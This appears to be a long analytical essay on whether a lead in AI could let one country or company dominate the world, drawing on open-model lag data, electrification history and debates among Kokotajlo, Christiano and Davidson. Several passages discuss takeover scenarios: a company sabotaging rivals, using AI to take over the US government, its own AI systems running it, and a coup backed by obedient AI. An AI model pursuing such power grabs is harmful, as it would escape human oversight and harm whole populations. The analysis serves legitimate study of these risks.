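The spread of AI capabilities is easiest to measure in open-weight models, because their release dates and test scores are public. For each open model, Raschka found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models had also been two to six months behind when they were released.

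Other measures of general ability give similar results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. Mozilla gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as permanently catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

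The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a specialized version of Epoch AI's index. In October 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and its GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

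Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One possible reason is that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. The exact figures may not hold for the newest models, but they are a reason to treat 93 days as the low end of the range.

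The leader's lead over its nearest rival, usually another closed laboratory, is smaller than the gaps these figures measure. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI's average gap between open and closed models is four months, or 8 points, so a 3-point gap would be about six weeks.

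### Sealing a laboratory

Kokotajlo thinks the British case tells us little about AI, because a whole economy leaks far more than a single project. Britain had to watch thousands of workers and many workshops, some of which gained by selling the technology, whereas a laboratory has one management that can decide who sees what. He also argues that leaks and spying would not speed up in step with research, because people in ordinary institutions would still carry them out. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, each month of secrecy would therefore protect more of it.

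His example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project but still needed four more years to make its own bomb. It also had to find uranium and build the plants to process it, so secrecy explains only part of the delay.

Britain's machine-makers had to hand over a spinning frame to sell it, but an AI laboratory can also sell access to a model while keeping the weights on computers it controls. The outputs customers receive reveal something about the model, but less than the weights would. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories might pull further ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A rival with few users could not copy this method even if it knew exactly how it worked.

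The published figures also leave out models that nobody outside the laboratory has tested. Raschka counts from the day a proprietary model becomes publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used its best model internally for six months before releasing it, a measured lead of three months would mean an actual lead of nine, unless its rivals were holding models back too.

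In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected organizations, so that they could fix flaws in their software first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone about five months later, although it was still 5 points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Restricting access therefore delayed the spread of these abilities by a few months at most. But this was not a test of real secrecy, because Anthropic had announced what the model could do, and GPT-5.5, which scored nearly as high, came out the same month as Mythos Preview. A laboratory that told nobody might stay ahead for longer, provided no rival was about to make the same discovery.

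Secrecy on that scale would be expensive, though Kokotajlo expected in 2019 that investors, a parent company or a government could support the leading project for about five years without sales. Forethought emphasizes the pressure to sell. American AI companies compete with one another, and any that refused to sell abroad would risk losing business to Chinese companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so much of the technology that American AI helped design would end up in places such as Germany, where local firms could study it.

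Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and calls this the most uncertain part of its analysis. It sees existing export controls on AI chips as a start, though these restrict hardware rather than knowledge.

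## Why electrification took decades, and whether AI adoption must

A developer that kept its best methods secret would still have to put them to use, and the argument from industrialization depends on this taking long enough for rivals to respond. The usual evidence is the electrification of American factories. Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, but electricity did not supply half the power for their machines until the late 1910s, and productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

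### From one motor to a new factory

Before electrification, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. As Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*, this engine or wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, production could stop in a room or even the entire factory.

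At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as before.

During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for about 40 workshops. This arrangement, called group drive, let one department work overtime without turning the shafts in all the others. It typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

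The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and removed the shafts altogether. This often took five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's highest demand. But managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could carry material through the space that belts had filled. Factories became lighter and cleaner, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. Manufacturers often got 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers, according to reports that the electrical engineer F. B. Crocker summarized in 1901.

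The table shows electricity's share of the power driving factory machines alongside productivity estimates by the economist John Kendrick, which Devine reprints. The productivity figures are rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
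| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1909 and 1919 electricity's share of factory power more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next ten years the share grew by about half, and output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also rose by about half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds a similar jump when comparing the 1920s with 1899 to 1914, so the First World War does not explain it. Buying motors evidently did much less for productivity than rebuilding factories around them.

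Factories were slow to adopt unit drive even though engineers understood its benefits by 1901. One obstacle was that machine tools had to be compatible with motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Another was the limited supply of cheap power. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and utilities became their main suppliers only in the following decade. David and Wright's main explanation is that replacing the old factories was unprofitable while they still worked. Unit drive therefore spread mainly through new factories, and the investment boom of the 1920s produced many of them at once.

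David and Wright credit rising wages as well as electricity for the surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage in industry was 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganize work just as the technology for doing so became cheap. If labour had stayed cheap, the surge might well have come later or been smaller.

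In 1990 the economist Paul David used this history to explain why computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, cites his figure that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting around 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. David thought it was as premature to write off computers in 1990 as it would have been to write off electricity in 1900. But in 1999 David and Wright warned against treating electricity's path as a forecast, because the spread of computers would depend on private and public decisions not yet made. The same warning applies to using the forty-year timeline from the history of factories to predict AI adoption.

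### How long other countries waited

American manufacturers had to work out how to use motors themselves, but countries that electrified later could copy them. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright see this as a typical advantage of followers, who need not repeat the pioneer's mistakes.

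Britain gained less from the change, however. The combined productivity of labour and capital in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5% a year in the United States during the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling. American high schools supplied workers who could quickly learn one new routine after another, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. A country that catches up with a rival's technology can therefore still fall further behind in output.

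In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated the "adoption lag", the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, across 166 countries. They inferred each lag from the shape of the country's usage curve, which rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and flattens later. The average lag was 45 years. Widespread use takes longer still, because the lag ends when a country first starts to use the technology.

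Adoption lags have become much shorter. In the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper, the average lag is 57 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average, and this trend began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the method to 31 technologies and finds that the average lag fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those after 2000.

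Electricity reached the United States about 37 years sooner than the average country, and Britain about 43 years sooner. Fink and colleagues find that even after new technologies arrive, developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced economies do. This gap widened over time for older technologies but shows signs of narrowing for those invented since 2000.

### Why slow adoption can favour the leader

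Slow adoption protects rivals only if they use the delay better than the leader does. Ding and Dafoe give reasons to doubt that rivals will. They argue that a general-purpose technology has broad but late military effects because it has many separate applications, each of which needs trained people and new ways of organizing them.

Electricity's military history fits this description. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s expected electric shells and rays of destruction, but armed forces mostly got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of ships' guns. The US Navy could have adopted radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Britain's navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only half of its battle fleet had a system for directing fire centrally.

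This slow pace did not help Russia catch up with Britain. Russian forces jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, in the first demonstration of electronic warfare. Yet when the First World War began, Britain's military communications were among the best of any major power and Russia's were among the worst. One of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

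Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference between the two armies to their countries' civilian electrical industries. Britain had a large one, with engineers whom the forces could recruit. Russia had no leading electrical company, and the war cut off the foreign suppliers it depended on for important components. Its electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Russia was also much poorer than Britain, so its failure might have had little to do with electricity. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which arrived in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia did far better with them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its boats in the Black Sea sank or captured 25 ships. A small group of skilled engineers could run a submarine service without the whole industry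 that electrifying an army required.

The comparison does not rule out poverty as the explanation, because a poor country can afford 18 submarines more easily than a national electrical industry. But even if poverty was the cause, electrification took decades, and that slowness favoured the country that was already ahead. This counts against Horowitz's suggestion that military uses of AI could spread quickly and might narrow the gaps between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo does not make a military electrified.

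They claim that a general-purpose technology reinforces the existing balance of power if the strongest militaries also have the best links to civilian industry, not that the leader always gains. Electricity did not make any country dominant. Britain and Germany both had strong electrical industries, and they fought each other for four years in the First World War. Like steamships and rifles, electricity widened the gap between strong and weak powers more than it upset the balance among the strong.

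Ding's account of America's rise through machine tools is part of his wider claim that the country that gains most from a new technology is the one that adopts it most widely, whether or not it made the original inventions. Ding and Dafoe accordingly think that a military needs access to a large pool of ordinary AI engineers more than it needs star researchers or the most advanced systems. If they are right, a three-month lead in the best model matters less than how many firms, hospitals and army units can make good use of last year's model. A large, well-educated country could then build a lasting advantage over decades without any single laboratory being able to take control.

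### The case that AI will also take decades

The best-known argument that AI will follow electricity's course is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform economies over decades because they think methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds. A review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates these terms with law firms. A better language model is an advance in methods, a legal research tool built on it is an application, and adoption comes when law firms widely start using the tool.

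In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists obstacles at each stage. Developers have to turn a model that can do a task into a product that does it reliably. Users then have to learn to work with the product, and organizations, laws and norms have to change. Narayanan's historical example of such changes is the electrification of factories. Some products also improve only through use, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades.

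Test scores are weak evidence about these later stages. Narayanan points out that an AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, argues more generally that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Narayanan uses radiology as a cautionary example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says the reason does not seem to be any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI.

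It is also hard to predict which uses of a new technology will matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized. A party trying to exploit a lead in AI could therefore invest in the wrong uses, as a government with a monopoly on electricity might have done in 1890.

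Narayanan's figures for adoption show that many people can use a technology before it has much economic effect. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875%. This implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. If AI use had spread to every working hour and nothing else had changed, output would have risen by a quarter. That would be a large gain, but it assumes that people go on doing the same jobs in the same way, as in a factory that installs an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

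### How the case looks in late 2026

The survey behind those adoption figures dates from August 2024, when AI could complete very little paid work unaided. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score it gave for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

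This answers Narayanan and Kapoor better than another exam result would, because the index measures finished work. The step from a capable model to one that can deliver a usable product was supposed to be slow, but for this kind of work much of it took 13 months. But the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, since they come with a written brief and a clear end point. A client can give one to an AI agent without reorganizing anything, so the index shows little about how soon a hospital or a car maker could reorganize around AI.

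Earlier technologies also give reason to expect that AI will spread faster than electricity did. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), computers and communications technology raised productivity faster and by more than steam did in its early years. Ding and Dafoe calculated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, but they acknowledged evidence that such delays have been getting shorter. The forty years that electrification took therefore looks more like an upper limit for AI than a central estimate.

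### Machines that can install themselves

The spread of electricity depended on how many engineers were available to redesign factories. In 1905 the utility Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free. Its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, sent engineers to help customers get the most from the motors, but each engineer could work on only one factory at a time. By contrast, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, teach the staff to use it, and suggest a better way to organize the work, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once.

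This objection is strong for the part of the delay caused by scarce skills, but weaker for the other causes. The naval officers who delayed radio for 15 years did not lack technical advice, and a hospital that needs a regulator's permission cannot get it sooner by using a more capable agent. Owners of working steel mills will still be reluctant to scrap them. But new firms can avoid some of these obstacles, as new factories did in the 1920s, and a firm that does all its work on computers can organize itself around AI without constructing a new building. Adoption will probably be fast in software and similar work, and much slower in medicine, government and heavy industry.

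According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the two exclude "superintelligent" AI, which they regard as an incoherent idea as usually conceived, from their account of how people and AI will divide up work. Their essay is therefore less reassuring to anyone who thinks such systems are possible.

### A leader may not need the whole economy

A narrow military use of a technology can arrive long before the technology transforms the economy, so a party that wants to control others with AI may not have to wait for hospitals and steel mills to adopt it. Britain defeated China with a small fleet when most British workers were still in traditional trades. Submarines went from the first modern design in 1900 to substantial fleets in all the leading navies by 1913. But they spread to rivals just as quickly, so a weapon that is developed quickly gives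 a decisive advantage only if others cannot copy it in time.

Armies may not adopt new technology quickly, even when they have good reason to. Before the First World War, the US Army struggled to keep its electrician-sergeants because it paid them about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills earned about $100. It also had to convert its coastal forts from direct to alternating current, because civilian industry had settled on the latter and a separate system cost too much. An army that relies on commercial AI could have similar problems with pay and technical standards.

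An AI laboratory is much better placed than most firms to adopt AI quickly, because its work already takes place on computers, its staff know the tools better than anyone, and one management can change how everybody works. It could put a new model to full use within weeks. If that model mainly helped build a better one, the laboratory's lead could grow while the rest of the economy was still learning to use the previous version.

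To turn that lead into power over others, the laboratory would still have to act on the outside world. Some ways of doing this, such as producing weapons, need factories and would take time. A cyberattack needs very little, because it works through computers the victims have already installed. Slow adoption elsewhere would help the attacker, since a power company that takes five years to add AI to its defences is exposed for that long. Narayanan wants governments to speed up the spread of AI and make society more resilient. He argues that trying to confine the technology to a few holders would make any shock more sudden.

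## What a lead is worth when progress speeds up

If everything in the nineteenth century had happened 10 or 100 times faster, the balance of power would probably have been the same. Inventors would have worked faster, but so would smugglers, foreign mechanics and diplomats forming alliances. Acceleration helps a leader only if some of these activities speed up more than others. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson have each built a simple model in which acceleration favours whoever is ahead, though Kokotajlo later withdrew one step of his argument.

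### Thirty years ahead of the world

Kokotajlo thinks that if the whole of Germany as it was in 1939 had been moved back to 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the rest of the world. More generally, he claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier.

Most of his evidence concerns weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, newer ships replaced those about a decade later, and the battleship *Dreadnought* later made its own predecessors obsolete. By "obsolete" he means that one new ship could defeat a fleet of the old type. Aircraft would win a dogfight against others built 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. He also argues that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers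 had not resisted.

If the AI transition runs 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, three years to about four months will bring as much change as 30 years did then. A lead of that length should therefore be enough for world domination. Technology companies are quite often a few months ahead of their competitors, whereas a 30-year lead in weapons sounds far-fetched.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition: they keep using everyone else's published research but stop sharing their own. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut the lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, they equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

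Britain's lead of nearly forty years in industry per head in 1860 did not extend to weapons, which makes it a useful check on the thought experiment. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, the *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain launched the *Warrior* a year later. Ironclads made both countries' older ships obsolete and left neither country far ahead. Kokotajlo's examples are good evidence that 30 years of weapons development was worth a great deal, but he acknowledges that no great power ever had that large a lead over the others.

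The thought experiment also moves Germany's army to 1910 without the world economy that supplied it. Its tanks and aircraft needed far more fuel than Europe could easily have provided in 1910, so the invasion might have stalled. A secretive AI company would have a similar difficulty. Even if it were the equivalent of 30 years ahead, its country's power stations, factories and soldiers would be no more advanced than anyone else's.

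### Christiano's replies

Kokotajlo argues that one project could get ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, in reply to the common objection that no project could discover that much. Suppose ten projects each make ten discoveries a year, and nine of them publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. The secretive project can use all 100 discoveries and each of the others can use only 90, so it is ahead of every competitor despite making only a tenth of the discoveries.

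Christiano replied that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund more research, so a project that refused to sell would have less to spend than its competitors and would fall behind. Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run, since investors or a rich parent company can support a project for years.

But the faster the economy grows, the less time a backer can do this. If the economy doubles every year and an investor's fortune stays the same, after three years the fortune is an eighth as large relative to the economy. Kokotajlo accepted much of this and suggested that a government could pay instead. Its tax revenue would grow with the economy, so a secret state project could keep up with companies that sold their products. A company could also sell access to its AI without handing over the weights.

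Christiano agreed with more of the argument about states than Kokotajlo had expected. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think the same of companies, because a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would need a large part of the world's spending, and he thought anything that large would be closer to a coalition of states than to a company.

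This concession seriously weakens any argument that uses Christiano's slogan to show there will be no decisive actor, because a state that can defeat all the others would be a decisive actor. His objection supports only the narrower claim that no company will get that far alone. Kokotajlo disputes even this, because small groups have often gained control of large ones. He pictures a company using lobbying and activism, helped by its technology, to take over the American government rather than going to war with it. He usually pictures the company's own AI systems already being in charge of the company by then.

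### The step Kokotajlo withdrew

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo realized he had treated a lead measured in ideas as one measured in years, an error his critics had missed.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year. They need three years to reach the leader's present position, so its lead is three years. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of only 0.3 years. To remain three years ahead, it would need 3,000 ideas that its rivals lack.

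Whether its stock grows that much depends on where its new ideas come from. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

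The same thing happens to the 300-idea lead. Suppose both projects gain 900 ideas a year from public research, and the leader adds 100 of its own and the rival 90. After a year the leader is 310 ideas ahead instead of 300. But the rival now gains 990 ideas a year, so it can gain 310 in less than four months.

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produced only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He said the corrected argument pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The 30% chance he gave in 2019 should not be treated as his considered estimate, although he still thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely with AI than in the past. He also still believed that a 30-year lead would have been enough after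 industrialization.

### Ideas or years

One reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate others would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in years. If so, a lead of 300 ideas would give about the same power whether it amounted to three years or, with faster progress, 0.3 years. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said a better model would probably work this way.

The table compares the two measures, using Kokotajlo's assumption that the lead needed for domination was 30 years in the industrial era and shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up.

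| Pace of progress | Rivals' new ideas per year | Leader's private ideas | Leader's lead | Lead needed | Ideas needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 100 | 300 | 3 years | 30 years | 3,000 |
| Ten times faster, same private stock | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 3,000 |
| Ten times faster, larger private stock | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 years | 3 years | 3,000 |

The two measures always agree. With 300 private ideas, the leader has a tenth of what it needs at either speed. The reader was therefore right that a shrinking lead in years need not mean a loss of power. The original argument still fails, because acceleration alone doesn't help the leader either, and it comes closer to domination only if its stock of private ideas grows.

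The leader starts three years' worth of ideas ahead of its nearest rival and needs to be 30 years' worth ahead, so it must gain another 27. If the whole transition contains as much progress as the 110 years of the Industrial Revolution, the leader would have to keep about a quarter of the world's progress to itself, whether the transition takes eleven years or one. Kokotajlo similarly guessed that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

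A quarter is a lot to keep secret for the whole of a transition, since an idea no longer counts once a rival steals or rediscovers it. Faster progress could help the leader, but only if copying speeds up less than discovery does. Suppose the leader makes 30 discoveries a year that nobody else has, and each stays secret for ten years. Its stock of secret discoveries levels off at 300. If it makes 300 a year and each still stays secret for ten years, the stock rises to 3,000. If each stays secret for only one year, the stock remains at 300.

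### When the larger economy grows faster

In an economic model published at Forethought in August 2025, Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others without having to fight.

A country's relative lead stays the same if it and its rivals grow exponentially at the same rate. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow by 3% a year, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century. But Davidson thinks growth could speed up continuously after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to invest. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

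He represents accelerating growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two economies start at 60 and 40, with k = 0.01, then at t = 1.5 the larger one has reached 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 and the smaller one 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. The larger economy's share has risen from 60% to 86%. At about t = 1.67, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so the model can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

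In Forethought's example, one country's economy is 50% larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. The smaller economy follows the same path and stays 14 years behind. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

These results assume that each country's growth depends only on its own output, so nothing one country learns helps the other. Davidson calls this case unrealistic, and a small change to his equation shows how much the results depend on it. In the changed equation, each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus some fraction of the other's, to represent discoveries that cross the border. The table gives the larger economy's share of combined output once that output has grown from 100 to 700.

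| Fraction of the other economy's output that also drives growth | Larger economy's share (60% at the start) |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Half | 68% |
| Nine-tenths | 61% |
| All | 60% |

If nine-tenths of the leader's progress spreads to other countries, the leader gains almost nothing from a sevenfold expansion of the world economy. This matches Kokotajlo's case in which 90% of new ideas are public. In both models, no decisive actor emerges if only a small share of progress stays with the leader, however fast progress is.

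### Trade and the fifty per cent threshold

One of four objections Davidson considers to his model is that countries trade, so how fast a country grows depends on the size of its trading bloc rather than its own size. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while all other countries traded with one another, they would have three-quarters of world output and would outgrow it. A country can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

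He thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. Multiplying the American side by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73% of the total. The same calculation for China starts at 1 to 4 and gives two-thirds.

The eightfold increase in Britain's share of world output depends on the starting date. Forethought measures it from 1500, when the share was 1%, to 1900, when it was 8%, but the first 260 of those years came before the Industrial Revolution. The next table repeats the calculation with later starting dates and Maddison's estimates, in which Britain's share peaked at 9.1% in 1870. The 1760 figure assumes that the share rose steadily between 1700 and 1820.

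| Period | Britain's share of world output | Multiple | Implied American share after a similar rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 | 1% to 8% | 8 | 73% |
| 1700–1870 | 2.9% to 9.1% | 3.1 | 51% |
| 1760–1870 | about 4% to 9.1% | 2.2 | 43% |
| 1820–1870 | 5.2% to 9.1% | 1.75 | 37% |

If the count starts in 1760, when industrialization began, a similar rise would leave the United States with about 43% of world output. Maddison's early figures are rough, so that share could easily be several points off, but no reasonable start date for the Industrial Revolution gives a share close to 70%. AI might raise the leader's share more than steam did, but the British precedent is not evidence that it will.

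Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could outgrow the rest without any such rise. But dozens of governments would be a decisive actor only if they could act together, and they would have to agree on whom to exclude and how to divide the gains.

### Going it alone

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on firms in many countries. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would greatly reduce every country's output, perhaps to a third of its previous level. But a country that produced more than half of world output before the break would still do so afterward, and could still outgrow the others.

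The loss might also be short-lived. An economy that falls to a third of its former size needs about 1.6 doublings to recover. That would take more than a generation at today's growth rates, about 19 months if output doubled every year, and about eleven days if it doubled every week. A leading country might even avoid the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or by using the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its advantage.

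This reply is convincing only if very fast growth has already begun. Until then, the government would be asking voters to accept a depression in return for dominance later, and its rivals would have time to prepare. The assumption that every country suffers equally also understates the leader's relative losses, because a country that stops trading loses all its foreign suppliers at once, while the others can still trade with each other.

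Davidson's objection about precedent is that members of a winning coalition could later use the same strategy against each other. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51.

He gives several reasons why this might not stop them. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do. The members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold the bloc together, because no smaller group within it would have a similar reason to break away. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from abandoning the other half. The objection is therefore much stronger against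 a loose alliance than against one state.

### Does copying speed up too?

Davidson is most persuaded by the objection that countries behind the leader can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States for decades. An American company that sells a new machine to a German customer keeps the whole price, while the rest of the country bears the loss of its technical advantage, so the government would have to block such sales to preserve the lead. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to excluding other democracies from trade, but he can imagine a small group doing so after a coup, with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy.

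In comments below the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about how fast copying would be. Kokotajlo extended his earlier point about leaks and spying to copying products. If one country's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, he argued, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a new product apart, understand it and build their own, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would replace the human researchers whom a foreign agency might recruit.

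Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as invention. Someone copying a product starts with clues its inventor did not have, and AI can help with both copying and inventing. Davidson turned out to be assuming that the copying country would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming it would have only human engineers or much weaker AI.

How much weaker depends on the speed of the takeoff. Davidson estimated that a country six months ahead in a very fast takeoff might have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He agreed that German firms relying on Chinese AI six months behind the best might then copy too slowly to catch up. Kokotajlo compared a six-month lead at 100 times the normal speed to a 50-year lead in military technology. He thought such a lead could be enough even for a small country, provided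 nobody attacked or blockaded it.

But German firms might not have to rely on the second-best AI. If two American companies had equally good systems and competed for customers, German firms could rent the best AI available and use it to copy American products. A single American company with no close competitor could refuse to let its AI do this, and would have good reason to, because slower copying could extend its lead. The speed of copying therefore depends partly on how many leaders there are when the acceleration begins.

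A large but temporary lead could have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that the leading country could claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system before other countries match its technology. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. If it could not, expansion into space would lock in the existing imbalance without making it larger.

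### Could one company do it?

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, and then protect it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. That would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour, counted by quality as well as quantity, but it would still need factories, machines and robots.

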